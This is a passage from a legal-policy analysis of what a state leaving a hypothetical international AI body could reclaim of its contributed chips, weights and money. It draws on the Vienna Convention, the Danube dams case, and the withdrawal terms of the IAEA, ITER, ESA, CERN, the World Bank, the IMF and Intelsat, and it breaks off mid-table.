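A contribution agreement between State A and the body falls outside the 1969 Convention, which covers only treaties between states. A second Vienna convention, reproduced by the Centre for International Law as *1986 VCLTIO* (1986), applies almost identical rules to treaties with international organisations. Under its Article 70, State A would get the same result if it ended the contribution agreement. The convention would also let either side start conciliation over a disputed exit. But the University of Oslo's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) lists the convention as not in force, so State A could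 cite it as evidence of custom but could not insist on conciliation. If the parties had written the contribution agreement as a contract under national law, that law would apply instead.

### If the charter has no withdrawal clause

Article 54 lets a state leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that a state may not withdraw unilaterally unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice. It must also leave the whole treaty, unless the treaty or the other parties allow partial withdrawal. Without such permission, State A could not renounce the clause under which it supplied chips and keep its access to the models.

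The International Court of Justice (1997) applied these ideas strictly in a dispute about dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build the dams together, but Hungary abandoned its share of the work in 1989. Czechoslovakia then began preparing to divert the river on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end in six days.

The treaty had no clause on termination. The Court found no sign that the two states meant to let either leave unilaterally, since they had set up a "long-standing and durable" arrangement for joint investment and operation. Hungary could therefore terminate the treaty only on one of the limited grounds in the Vienna Convention, and the Court rejected every ground Hungary offered.

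An AI body would be a joint investment too, which makes the missing withdrawal clause in MacAskill's draft treaty more serious. A state that wanted to leave could argue that the draft resembles an alliance, and some members of the International Law Commission thought alliances should carry a right to leave. The Commission's majority disagreed and looked for evidence of what the parties intended. The final Convention allows withdrawal on wider grounds than the Commission's draft, because it added the nature of the treaty as a separate basis. The other states could answer that MacAskill's treaty sets a deadline for renegotiation, so it already plans for change without giving any state a right to leave.

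State A would worsen its position by leaving without a right to do so. Under Article 60, an unjustified repudiation is a material breach, so the remaining members could unanimously suspend or end their treaty relations with State A. They could also claim compensation, and the body would still hold the assets.

### "We never validly joined"

State A would gain most from showing that its consent was invalid. Termination ends a treaty from a certain date and does not undo earlier acts, whereas invalid consent has no legal force from the beginning. Under Article 69, State A and the other members could then require one another to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without the transfers.

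Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can argue that its consent to join was invalid if it joined in breach of its own law on who may conclude treaties. The rule it broke must be of fundamental importance, and the breach must have been "manifest", meaning objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice. A new government might argue, for example, that its predecessor signed away billions of dollars of chips without the legislative vote that the constitution required.

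The United States would find this hard to prove. Under the Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can represent the country without further proof of authority. The United States also enters agreements by several routes, and a foreign government cannot easily tell when the Constitution requires a Senate vote. A missing vote would be more obvious in a country whose constitution plainly required parliament to approve every treaty.

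A breach of some other domestic law would probably not be enough. A statute barring officials from giving away federal property, for instance, would not be a rule on competence to conclude treaties. The statute might matter more in a national court, where State A could argue that title never passed because the official lacked authority. The international and domestic answers can differ. According to the 1971 report to Nixon, the US delegation supported Article 46 on the understanding that it did not affect the domestic consequences of breaking such rules.

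Delay is also a problem because, under Article 45, a state loses the right to rely on Article 46 if it knew the facts and still accepted the treaty, either expressly or through its conduct. According to the 1971 report, acceptance through conduct was likely to arise most often. State A had voted on the body's board and used its models for three years. The test concerns the conduct of the state, which remains the same state after an election, so it would not help the new government to protest that it never accepted any of this.

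Even if State A won, it might not get the chips back. Restoration applies to both sides, so State A might have to account for the profits and access it had received. Acts that the other members performed in good faith would not become unlawful merely because State A's consent was invalid. If only its consent to the charter was invalid, its claim would be against the other member states, which would have to use their votes to make the body return the assets. A direct claim against the body would probably require the contribution agreement to be invalid too. Britain warned during the drafting that restoration would be hard once states had largely carried out a treaty, and that it was unclear who could demand it or how.

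Fraud and error can also make consent invalid. If another founder persuaded State A to join by lying about the chips it would contribute, State A could rely on Article 49, and the dishonest founder could not use Article 69 to demand its own contribution back. Error is a narrower ground because State A must have been wrong about a fact it believed to exist when it joined, and that belief must have been an essential basis for its consent. A mistaken forecast of how fast AI would progress would not qualify.

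### Breach by other members

State A's new government might instead complain that another member denied it the model access the charter promised. Article 60 gives remedies for a material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. The International Law Commission chose "material" over "fundamental" so that the test could include secondary provisions that had persuaded a state to join. Denying a state its guaranteed share of computing time could therefore be a material breach.

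The remedy is weaker in a treaty with many parties. The other parties can terminate the treaty because of one member's breach only if they all agree. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the member at fault. If the breach radically changes every member's position, any innocent member can suspend its own performance towards everyone. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, where one country's secret rearmament threatens all the others. A member of an AI body that secretly copied the joint model for its own weapons programme might create a similar threat.

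Suspending the treaty would let State A stop deliveries but not take back what it had already given. Article 72 also requires the parties to avoid acts during the suspension that would obstruct the treaty's resumption, and removing the body's main computing cluster would probably do so. Even if all the members not in breach agreed to terminate the treaty, Article 70 would preserve the completed transfers.

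Termination for breach can also fail if a state gives notice before the breach occurs or has already breached the treaty itself. Hungary complained that Czechoslovakia had broken the dam treaty by diverting the Danube, but Hungary gave notice in May 1992, five months before the diversion began. The Court held that the notice was premature and that Hungary had in any case prejudiced its right to terminate by abandoning its own works earlier. State A would face the same objection if it had withheld its own payments before complaining.

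If the body itself broke the contribution agreement, State A could terminate the agreement without anyone else's support, because it has only two parties. State A would still need a return clause to recover chips it had given outright.

A claim for reparation is separate from the right to end a treaty, and could result in a payment. The International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) ordered Hungary and Slovakia to compensate each other for the damage each had caused, and to settle the construction accounts under the treaty. Any compensation for State A would depend on the loss the breach caused it, which could be much less than the value of everything it contributed.

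### Changed circumstances

Under Article 62, a new government can rely on changes since its predecessor signed only in narrow conditions. The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. It must affect circumstances that existed when they made the treaty and were an essential basis of their consent, and it must radically transform the obligations still to be performed.

The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea even though, between 1977 and 1992, communism collapsed in both countries, they moved to market economies, the project's expected profits fell and scientists learned more about its environmental effects. The Court held that the political conditions were not closely enough linked to a treaty about energy, flood control and navigation. It saw no proof that profits would fall far enough to transform the obligations, and it did not accept that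 the environmental developments were completely unforeseen. The treaty also let the parties adapt the project. The Court said that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

An election in State A is very unlikely to be enough, since the end of communism was not. When the International Law Commission discussed this point, some members wanted to state that a change of government policy could never justify leaving a treaty, while others thought that a radical realignment might matter in a military alliance. The Commission left the exclusion out because it expected claims based on mere changes of policy to fail the article's conditions.

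Rapid progress in AI is a better argument than a change of policy, but the members created the body because they expected progress. State A would need to show something more specific, for example that everyone had joined on the basis that no model could operate without human staff, and that a later model had turned a research project into something with entirely different duties and risks. The other members would reply that people had publicly debated such systems for years before the treaty.

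A successful plea under Article 62 would give State A little that it lacked. The article can justify withdrawal, but State A may already have the right to withdraw under the charter, and the Commission expected the article to have little relevance to treaties that a party can leave by notice. Article 62 deals with obligations still to be performed, so it does not cover a completed delivery of chips. Under Article 70, the body would still hold title to those chips.

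### Unjust enrichment

Many national legal systems make a person give back a benefit received without a legal basis at someone else's expense. State A could argue by analogy that the body should not keep $10 billion of chips that State A could no longer use. The claim has obvious moral appeal if State A leaves soon after paying.

The body would reply that the agreement under which State A made the gift was a legal basis for the transfer. A bargain is not unjust merely because State A later regrets it, and State A received voting rights and access to the models while it was a member. Its claim would be strongest if it had handed over the chips in return for something specific that the body never provided, or if its consent had been invalid, leaving the transfer without a legal basis.

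When the Vienna Convention was being drafted, some governments asked for a rule on cases where one party had performed its side of a treaty and the other had benefited before the treaty ended. The International Law Commission did not disagree with the idea of an "equitable adjustment", but it thought the right adjustment would depend too much on the facts of each case for a general rule. It left the matter to the duty to perform treaties in good faith.

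That gives State A a reasonable argument for a negotiated payment, but no formula for calculating it and no automatic right to recover its property. A tribunal that accepted the claim might let the body keep the chips but order it to pay for the benefit it retained, minus what State A had received. State A would also need a court or tribunal with jurisdiction over the body, and international organisations are usually immune from suit in national courts.

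### What State A could claim

Suppose State A validly withdraws and neither the charter nor the contribution agreement has a return clause. The table compares an ordinary exit with the unlikely case in which a tribunal finds that State A's consent to both the charter and the agreement was invalid.

| Contribution | After an ordinary withdrawal | If State A's consent was invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, given outright | The body still owns it, although it stands in State A | State A can ask for it back |
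| Chips, given outright | The body still owns them in both countries | State A can ask for the surviving chips |
| Chips, on loan | State A can collect them when the loan terms allow | State A may not have to wait for the loan to end |
| Model weights, given outright | The body keeps its copy and its rights | State A can ask for the rights back and for deletion of the copy, but its claim to models trained from the weights is doubtful |
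| Cash, already paid | State A has no claim to a refund | State A can ask for repayment, less the benefits it received |

The location of the chips does not change these results. State A may find it easier to take the $5 billion of chips in its own territory than the $5 billion in State B, but if it gave both groups outright, the body has the same title to each.

Before acting on one of the Convention's special grounds, State A would have to notify the other members of its reasons under Article 65 and normally give them at least three months to object. If any of them objected, State A and the other members would have to seek a peaceful settlement. If they reached none within twelve months, any party to the Convention could start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. A party could take the matter to the International Court of Justice under the Convention only if the dispute concerned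 the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on aggression. If State A were the United States, which has not joined the Convention, the conciliation procedure would not be available as of right.

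## What do the IAEA, ITER and ESA treaties say about a departing member's contributions?

A charter can set its own rule for contributions after a withdrawal, so State A would look there first. The nearest models for an AI body's charter are the treaties of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), ITER, the European Space Agency (ESA) and CERN, which all hold physical technology for their members. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, and ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. None of the four organisations' treaties gives a departing member a general right to take back what it supplied, and most of the exit terms concern what the member still owes.

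The table compares the Statute of the IAEA, the ITER agreement published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1975), and CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953).

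| | IAEA | ITER | ESA | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest exit | Five years after the Statute took effect, or whenever a member will not accept an amendment | Ten years after the agreement took effect | Six years after the convention took effect | Seven years after the convention took effect |
| Notice | In writing, with no set period | Until the end of the financial year after the year of notice | Same as ITER | Same as ITER, or a later date the member chooses |
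| Continuing debts | Budget dues for the year of exit, and project contracts | Construction share, plus a decommissioning share if it leaves during operation | Share of spending already approved, plus any further obligations agreed with the agency | None in the exit clause, but the pension fund requires a share of any shortfall |
| Assets supplied | Depends on the supply agreement | No right of return | No right of return, but the state keeps rights already acquired | No right of return |
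| Host rule | None | The host party cannot leave | The leaving state compensates the agency for property lost on its territory | None on withdrawal |

### Lock-in and notice

State A's new government took office three years after the transfer. If the AI body was brand new when State A joined, none of the four lock-in periods would have ended. The government would have to wait another two years under the IAEA's rule, three under ESA's, four under CERN's and seven under ITER's.

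Only the IAEA lets members withdraw early. Its amendments bind every member once two thirds have accepted them, so a member that will not accept an amendment may withdraw at any time. MacAskill's draft treaty does not give this right to members outvoted on an amendment.

All four periods run from the date the treaty took effect, regardless of when a member joined. CERN's seven years ended in 1961, and ITER's ten ended in 2017. A state joining any of these bodies today could therefore give notice almost at once, although CERN's council can set a minimum period for taking part in a particular programme. An AI charter meant to hold every member for ten years would have to count from the date each one joined.

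At ITER, ESA and CERN, a state that gives notice in January waits almost two years to leave, and one that gives notice in December waits just over one.

### Lending to the nuclear "bank"

The IAEA's supply clauses are the closest precedent for a shared stock of chips, because its founders expected it to handle large amounts of dangerous and valuable material. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 partly to move nuclear material out of military stockpiles. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both worked for the American side in the negotiations, report in *Atoms for Peace* that the United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 when states adopted the Statute in October 1956. Britain had offered 20 kilograms and the Soviet Union 50.

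Under Article IX, a member decides how much material to offer and agrees the terms with the agency. The member may store the material itself or, if the agency consents, in the agency's depots. If the agency asks, the member must deliver even material it stores itself, without delay, to another member or, if the agency's own facilities need it, to the agency. The agency could therefore act as a bank, holding deposits, or as a clearing house, directing transfers between members.

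Unless the agency's board decided otherwise, each offer lasted one calendar year. Bechhoefer and Stein thought the main suppliers would not have committed for longer before seeing how well the agency worked. They also considered a single year unrealistic, since a reactor needs fuel throughout its life.

The IAEA Statute leaves open whether a supplier sells its material to the agency or leases it. Article XIII provides for "reimbursement" unless the two sides agree otherwise, but Bechhoefer and Stein found that word inconclusive. They approved of the gap because it let the board adapt each agreement to the project and to national law. They thought the legal form was "relatively unimportant" as long as safeguards against military use applied. That may be true for preventing the spread of weapons, but a departing supplier could normally reclaim only material it had leased.

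Two other rules make it harder to reclaim particular items. A supplier cannot insist that the agency keep its material separate or use it in a chosen project. The agency must protect the material in its possession against "forcible seizure" and spread its stocks so that no country or region holds a large concentration. Bechhoefer and Stein suggested storing the stocks on an island, where staff could dump them into the sea in an emergency. The kill switches in MacAskill's plan would serve a similar purpose.

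If State A had supplied its chips on these terms, the half in its own data centres would be fairly safe. It would have to hand over any chips the body asked for while its offer lasted, but it could keep the rest when it left. The half in State B would form part of a general stock. State A's chips, unlike uranium, would still be identifiable by serial number, but State A could demand those particular chips back only if its supply agreement entitled it to them.

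A member that withdraws from the IAEA is still bound by its project contracts and still owes its budget dues for that year. If State A had contracted to supply chips for another member's project, it would have to deliver them even after leaving. The withdrawal clause does not address payment for material already supplied, but a right to payment that State A had earned before leaving should survive under the general rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention.

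### Return powers aimed at rule-breakers

The IAEA Statute's two clauses on recovering material do not help a departing donor. Both apply when a state that received material or equipment for an agency project breaks the conditions, for example by using it for military purposes. The board first calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members and to the United Nations. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the agency may suspend its assistance and withdraw the material and equipment that it or another member supplied (Article XII.A.7), or call for their return (Article XII.C).

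A supplier's decision to leave does not trigger these powers. Even when a breach does, the Statute does not require the agency to return the recovered material to the original supplier. Bechhoefer and Stein also recognised that recovery would depend on the cooperation of the state holding the material.

Article XII.A.5 comes closer to what State A would want. Reactors produce plutonium as they run, and a state with an agency-backed reactor must deposit any surplus with the agency so that it cannot build up a stockpile. The agency must return the deposit promptly if the state asks for it. This clause was part of a compromise with India, which had objected that the agency would gain perpetual and far-reaching power over the economic life of states.

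India's success suggests that a determined state can obtain a right of return while the members are still negotiating. But the state may use the returned plutonium only for peaceful purposes and under continuing safeguards. State A might get its chips back under a similar clause if it accepted inspections, but probably not if it was leaving to build a rival model in secret.

North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, days after the board suspended most technical assistance to it in a dispute over inspections. The agency maintained that its inspection agreement with North Korea still applied because it was separate from membership and tied to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea had received help from the agency and did not supply its nuclear material, so the withdrawal did not test a donor's right to reclaim contributions. However, it is an example of a separate agreement outlasting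 membership, as State A's contribution agreement might.

### Equipment built into a shared machine

ITER's members contribute components, staff and cash. Under Article 26 of the ITER Agreement, withdrawal does not affect a member's contribution to the cost of construction. A member that has delivered magnets for the reactor cannot reclaim them by withdrawing, and one that has not fully paid its construction share still owes the rest.

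The rule makes sense for a fusion reactor, since removing one member's components could stop the machine from working. It is less convincing for AI chips, because a data centre can usually keep running with fewer chips and its operator can replace the missing ones. State A could reasonably ask for a softer rule on chips, but the other members would reply that losing $10 billion of them during a training run could still ruin the project.

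At ESA, members choose which optional programmes to join, and the agency owns the satellites and equipment "acting on behalf of the participating States". This wording is weak support for a departing state's claim to a share in the property, because the same article leaves any transfer of ownership to the agency's council. The state keeps "the rights it has acquired" up to its exit, but these are more likely to include the right to use inventions already disclosed to it than part-ownership of a satellite.

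Under ESA's convention, a new member makes a special payment related to the current value of the agency's assets, unless it belonged to one of ESA's predecessors. CERN also charges late joiners for past capital spending. In both cases, the money normally reduces what the other members pay. Neither convention provides for a matching payment to a member that leaves, as some organisations with share capital do.

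A departing member also gives up its share of any surplus if the organisation later closes. ESA and CERN would each divide a surplus among the states that were still members at closure, in proportion to what they had paid in. A state that had left a year earlier would receive nothing, however much it had contributed. If the AI body copied this rule and had more assets than debts, State A would do better to persuade the other members to dissolve it than to leave alone. If the body was in deficit, State A would do better to leave before it closed, because the remaining members would have to cover the loss.

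### The bill for leaving

A state that asks for the return of $10 billion of chips could face a large counterclaim. A state that leaves ITER while the reactor is operating must pay its agreed share of the cost of decommissioning it. A state that leaves ESA must pay its share of the spending approved in the budget for the year it gives notice and in earlier budgets. ESA and the departing state must also "jointly determine" any additional obligations, so the agency can ask for more but cannot set the amount alone.

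A state can leave one of ESA's optional programmes without leaving the agency if costs rise more than 20% above the agreed level. It must still pay its share of commitments already approved for the current phase. The participants can also agree unanimously at the outset that any state that leaves early must pay its entire share of the original budget. State A might value a similar right in an AI body, given how fast the cost of leading computing clusters has been rising. State A could then stop further spending on a cluster that had become too expensive, but it would not get back chips it had already supplied.

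CERN's withdrawal clause does not mention debts, but a departing state has to pay its share of pension liabilities that the fund's assets do not cover, according to the CERN Pension Fund's *Statement of Funding Principles* (2019). The CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners in case of withdrawal* puts the liability at about 7 billion Swiss francs for pensions and another 3 billion for health insurance.

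Spain paid 85.3 million francs to CERN in 2023, or 7.26% of members' contributions, according to *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (Aguilar-Benitez, 2023). If the 7 billion francs is the shortfall after counting the fund's assets, and CERN divided it in the same proportions as its budget, Spain would owe about 500 million francs, or roughly six years of contributions. An AI body with expensive staff and long electricity contracts could build up similar obligations.

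### Assets on the departing state's territory

State A has a laboratory and $5 billion of the body's chips on its soil. Under ESA's convention, a departing state in this position must compensate the agency for "any loss of property on its territory", unless the two reach a special agreement that lets the agency keep using the property or continue some of its work there.

The clause could mean the state may keep the property if it pays. A better reading is that the clause provides compensation for a loss without authorising the state to cause one, because another part of the convention protects the agency's property from confiscation and expropriation wherever it is. On either reading, if State A had given the chips outright and then kept them, it would owe the body compensation, because the clause makes no exception for property that the departing state donated.

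The special agreement may be better for both sides. The body could keep running the laboratory in State A, and State A, though no longer a member, could charge rent or ask for some computing time. ESA's convention gives neither side a right to such an agreement, so the terms of any agreement would depend on how badly each side needed the other.

The ITER agreement forbids its host party, Euratom (the European Union's nuclear energy community), to leave. Euratom must provide the land free of charge for as long as the agreement lasts, initially 35 years. After the experiments end, the organisation hands the reactor to France, the host state, together with a fund to pay for dismantling it. The site will be radioactive, and France has to clean it up.

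An AI charter that copied ITER's rule would have to define "host". If the term covered every country with a major data centre, neither State A nor State B could leave. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would be a host, so the rule could prevent the most powerful member from leaving while the treaty lasted. The American government might refuse to join on those terms, but the other members could still want the rule because a departing host would be the state best placed to disrupt the project.

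CERN's convention does not stop a host state from leaving. If the organisation dissolves, the state where it has its seat is responsible for winding it up, subject to any agreement among the members. That state must share any surplus with the other members.

### Licences that outlast membership

ITER's rules on intellectual property are the most useful of the four as a guide to handling model weights. A member keeps ownership of existing technology it brings to the project. But if that technology is part of equipment the member supplies, and the project needs it, the member must grant the organisation and the other members an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use it for publicly sponsored fusion research.

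The rules are narrower for trade secrets, which matter more in AI. The organisation gets an irrevocable licence to use them to build, run and repair the reactor, and must keep them confidential. The other members do not automatically get this licence. The owner only has to use its "best efforts" to offer them a commercial licence or sell them equipment containing the technology.

All these licences continue after a member withdraws. On similar terms, State A would still own the weights it contributed, but it could not make the body stop using them or delete its copy. The body's licence might also cover new models trained from those weights, if the drafters defined the permitted uses broadly enough.

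State A would gain something from the same rule. ITER licenses its own inventions to its members irrevocably for fusion research, and a member that leaves keeps the licences it already has. State A could then keep using the body's earlier inventions for the permitted purposes, though it would probably have no claim to anything the body developed after it left. A licence would be of little use for a model whose weights State A had never received, so the charter would also need to specify when members get copies of the weights.

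### Who would settle a dispute

ESA's convention gives a departing state the best chance of a binding decision. Any party to a dispute, including the agency, can demand arbitration, and the result is final. At ITER, the parties must consult each other and can ask for mediation, but no party can force another into arbitration. If the AI body copied ITER's rules, State A might have a good claim but be unable to take it to a tribunal unless the other side agreed.

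The IAEA and CERN treaties refer disputes to the International Court of Justice unless the parties agree on another method. Only states can be parties to cases before the court, so State A could sue another member but not the body itself. The IAEA can ask the court for an advisory opinion, which would not bind State A or the agency in the way a judgment would.

### Spain leaves CERN

Spain's withdrawal from CERN formally took effect on 31 December 1968, though it is often dated to 1969. Spain had joined at the start of 1961 and soon struggled with the cost. CERN cut Spain's contributions by 50% for 1964, 35% for 1965 and 20% for 1966, according to CERN's *Spain quits*. Spain then asked for another 35% cut from 1967. The finance committee rejected the request, but Aguilar-Benitez reports that the council allowed 20%. In the summer of 1968, Spain asked to pay half its normal contribution for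 the next five years and said it would otherwise leave.

The Spanish government sent letters of withdrawal in August and October 1968, then asked CERN to suspend them while it looked for a way to stay. In June 1969 it wrote that it had found none and that its withdrawal would take effect from December 1968. Under the convention's current text, notice given in 1968 would have taken effect at the end of 1969. The rule may have been different before members amended the convention in 1971, but the council was asked only to take note of the date Spain gave.

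Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) recalls that Spain said it could not afford its share of a growing budget. Aguilar-Benitez, a physicist who trained in Spain during those years, also mentions anger that CERN had left the Spanish site El Escorial off its shortlist for a new accelerator. He suspects this was partly an excuse.

CERN's account of the exit mentions no refund, and the convention did not entitle Spain to one. Spain also lost scientists, as some of its doctoral students at CERN stayed there or moved to other laboratories, and three researchers left the national nuclear research centre in Madrid. The few who remained kept analysing data from CERN's experiments with help from a group at CERN, so some cooperation continued without membership.

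Spain returned in 1983. CERN let it pay a reduced contribution for the first six years, starting at 30% of the normal amount.

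## When is a departing member paid for its share?

Spain left CERN without a refund because CERN's convention gives members no stake that the laboratory must buy back. Some other organisations give their members shares, pay for those shares when a member leaves, and keep the loans, satellites or machines that the members' capital bought. If an AI body worked this way, State A would ask for money instead of its chips. It would not have to prove that it still owned the chips, and the dispute would be about the price of its shares.

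### How the World Bank settles with a former member

The World Bank's original lending arm is the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD). Its members subscribe capital but pay in only part of it, and they promise the rest in case the Bank needs it to meet its obligations. Under Article VI of the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, a member can leave at any time, and its membership ends on the day the Bank receives written notice. The settlement takes longer:

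1. The Bank buys back the member's shares at "the value shown by the books of the Bank" on the day membership ends. This book value depends on what the accounts record for the Bank's assets and debts, and may differ from what a buyer would pay.
2. The Bank pays nothing for the first six months.
3. The Bank holds back enough to cover whatever the government, its central bank or its agencies still owe it as borrowers or guarantors. It can use that money to pay the debts as they fall due.
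4. If loans or guarantees that were outstanding at the exit later go bad, and the losses exceed the reserve the Bank then had against them, the former member must repay part of the price. It owes the amount by which those losses would have lowered the price on the day it left.

The former member also remains liable for its unpaid subscription if the Bank needs the money to cover losses on that older business. It has no share in profits or losses on new loans.

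Suppose State A held 40% of an AI body with these rules and left after the body had guaranteed a loan to a data-centre builder. If the builder defaulted two years later and the body lost $5 billion that it had no reserve to cover, State A would have to pay back $2 billion. The clause covers only losses on lending, so an AI body that copied it word for word could not reclaim money from State A if a model became obsolete.

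The same terms apply to a member that the Bank forces out, so an AI body with similar terms would owe money even to a state it had expelled for breaking the rules.

If the Bank permanently stops lending within six months of a member's exit, the former member loses its right to the book price and instead shares in the liquidation alongside the remaining members. The Bank pays creditors first, and members receive nothing until a majority of the governors, holding a majority of the votes, approves a distribution. The Bank then values its assets as of the distribution date and divides them in proportion to shareholdings. It pays each member in that member's own debts to the Bank, in the member's own currency, and in gold or other acceptable money, and divides any remaining assets among the members.

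That last step is the only point in Article VI where a member might receive assets other than money or debt. If the body closed soon after State A's exit, State A would have to wait behind the creditors, but it would get a share of the assets' current value, which might be far above their book value.

### The IMF and Cuba's two exits

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to members that are short of foreign currency, using money that each member pays in as its quota. Article XXVI and Schedule J of the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020) govern the settlement with a departing member. The two sides first try to agree on terms. If they can't, the IMF owes the member its quota plus anything else due to it, minus the member's debts, but pays nothing for six months. Whichever side still owes money may then have up to five years to pay it.

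The quota is a fixed sum, so a departing member does not share in the IMF's accumulated reserves. Under a similar rule, State A would get back what it had subscribed to the AI body, less its debts, whether the body's models had succeeded or failed.

Cuba left both institutions, withdrawing from the World Bank at the end of 1960. The IBRD's *Sixteenth Annual Report* (1961) puts the value of Cuba's shares at $7 million. The Bank subtracted the $6,288,340 it still held in Cuban currency and notes, which was most of what Cuba had paid in, leaving Cuba with a net claim of $711,660.

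The valuation seems to have left out the Bank's reserves, which stood at $602 million in June 1961. The Bank gave round figures of $7 million for Cuba and $800,000 for the Dominican Republic, which left at about the same time. Those figures suggest that it counted only the capital each country had paid in. Members had paid in about $2 billion in total, so a proportionate share of the reserves would have raised the price by more than a quarter. A charter that promises "book value" should therefore specify whether the price includes retained profits. The same question mattered when the United Kingdom left the European Investment Bank.

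Cuba owed the IMF money when it withdrew in 1964. Fulgencio Batista's government had borrowed small amounts in 1957 and 1958, and Fidel Castro's government repeatedly asked for more time to repay. According to the IMF's *Becoming a Universal Institution*, the Fund insisted on a settlement in 1963, and Castro refused and took Cuba out the next year. Cuba still repaid the loans over the five years after it left.

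Both cases suggest that an organisation can settle accounts with a hostile former member. But the sums were small, and neither institution had to raise billions of dollars to buy out one of its largest shareholders.

A member can also use its ordinary rights to take assets out before its membership is in danger. In October 1971, the government in Taiwan held China's seats at the IMF and the United Nations, and expected to lose the UN seat. A few days before the UN vote, it drew out the reserve assets it had paid into the Fund, according to the IMF's *Toward Universal Membership*, though it still had to put equivalent assets back later. If State A were entitled to copies of the joint models, it could similarly collect the latest weights before giving notice.

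### Intelsat's shares followed use

Intelsat is a closer comparison than either bank because it owned advanced technology that its members paid for and used. Forethought proposes it as a model for AI, but mainly for how its members shared votes and benefits. Its rules on departing investors are in two linked texts from 1971, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* and an Operating Agreement. Both took effect in 1973. States joined the main Agreement, and each then either signed the Operating Agreement itself or chose a telecommunications company to sign it. The signatory to the Operating Agreement provided the money.

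Each investor's share equalled its percentage of all members' use of the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05%. Intelsat measured use by the charges each investor had to pay over the previous six months. It recalculated the shares every March, and again whenever an investor joined or left. An investor could ask for a smaller share than its growing use required, but it got one only if others agreed to take more.

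When the shares changed, investors whose shares had grown paid those whose shares had shrunk, through Intelsat and at book value. An investor that used the satellites less could therefore recover much of its money without leaving.

If an AI body had $60 billion of book equity (recorded assets minus debts), a state whose share of computing use fell from 40% to 10% would receive $18 billion from the other members. MacAskill's draft treaty does not allow this kind of gradual exit because it fixes the founders' equity in advance.

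### What Intelsat paid an investor that left

Article XVI of the Intelsat Agreement allowed any Party or Signatory to withdraw voluntarily. A withdrawal took effect three months after notice, or at the next recalculation of shares if the notice requested it. The departing investor lost its votes as soon as Intelsat received the notice, so it had no vote on its own settlement.

Intelsat's board had to send a departing investor a proposed settlement within three months of the exit. Under Article 21 of the Operating Agreement, the price was the investor's share multiplied by a valuation of the whole organisation. The valuation formula in Article 7 started with "the original cost of all assets as recorded in INTELSAT accounts", then subtracted accumulated amortisation (the part of the cost already written off) and Intelsat's debts. A final adjustment covered any difference between the return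 on capital that Intelsat owed its investors and what it had paid them. The formula did not consider what a buyer would offer for the satellites.

The investor also had to pay its share of contracts that Intelsat had specifically authorised before the notice, unless the board excused it. Under the same rule, if the AI body had authorised $10 billion of chip orders before State A gave notice, State A would have to contribute another $4 billion after deciding to leave. Intelsat would eventually repay such contributions along with the price of the investor's share, so the departing investor was in effect lending it money.

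Intelsat repaid departing members slowly. It could spread repayment over a period "consistent with the period over which other Signatories will be repaid their capital contributions", with interest at a rate the board set. Intelsat used its revenue first to cover running costs, operating funds and capital repayments to current investors, then to pay former investors, and last to pay current investors a return on their capital.

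A former investor that disputed the figure could go to arbitration, but Intelsat's own arbitration procedure applied only if both sides agreed to use it.

Intelsat also required an investing company to leave at the same time as its home state. If only the company withdrew, the state had to take its place, name another investor or leave too. Under such a rule, an AI company from State A could not keep its shares in the body after State A's new government pulled out, but it would be paid for them.

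### Who kept the satellites and inventions

Article V of the INTELSAT Agreement provided that "INTELSAT shall be the owner of the INTELSAT space segment", meaning the satellites and the equipment that controlled them. A departing investor kept any earth stations it owned but had no claim to a satellite.

Before 1973, under the interim arrangements of 1964, the satellites and other property were "owned in undivided shares by the signatories", so each investor owned a share in all of it. The Operating Agreement transferred that property to Intelsat.

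Investors from states that had not joined the new arrangements when those arrangements took effect were entitled to a buy-out. Intelsat had three months to offer each one its share of the book valuation, minus its debts and plus interest at close to market rates. An investor that accepted would normally receive the money within 90 days. If the two sides still disagreed after a year, Intelsat had to set aside the amount it had offered, and the investor could ask for arbitration if both sides could agree on a tribunal.

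MacAskill's interim treaty would need a similar buy-out clause. Without one, a founder that rejected the definitive terms would hold equity in the old arrangement but have no agreed way to turn it into cash.

Joint ownership could matter more for AI than it did for satellites, because a court or arbitrator could divide 100,000 identical chips among their owners but could not divide a working satellite. If State A owned part of the chips and not just shares in the body, it could at least argue for a physical division.

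Intelsat acquired only those rights in inventions that were "necessary in the common interests of INTELSAT and the Signatories", and the contractors that did the work normally kept ownership. Investors could use the inventions without payment in connection with Intelsat's satellites, and for other purposes on fair and reasonable terms. An investor that withdrew kept the rights it had already acquired, if they would otherwise have continued. But the free use was limited to Intelsat's own system, so it would not have helped much with building a rival one.

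MacAskill's draft makes the organisation the owner of the models. Under Intelsat's approach, by contrast, a company in State A that developed a model for the body might own the techniques behind it, and State A could leave with a strong domestic developer even though the body kept the hardware. It is debatable whether the weights would count as "inventions and technical information", so an AI charter would need to name them.

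### State A's $24 billion

Suppose State A holds 40% of the AI body's shares when it leaves after three years, and the charter provides for repurchase at book value. The body's accounts, with invented figures, show:

| | Book value |
|---|---|
| Chips that State A supplied | $4 billion |
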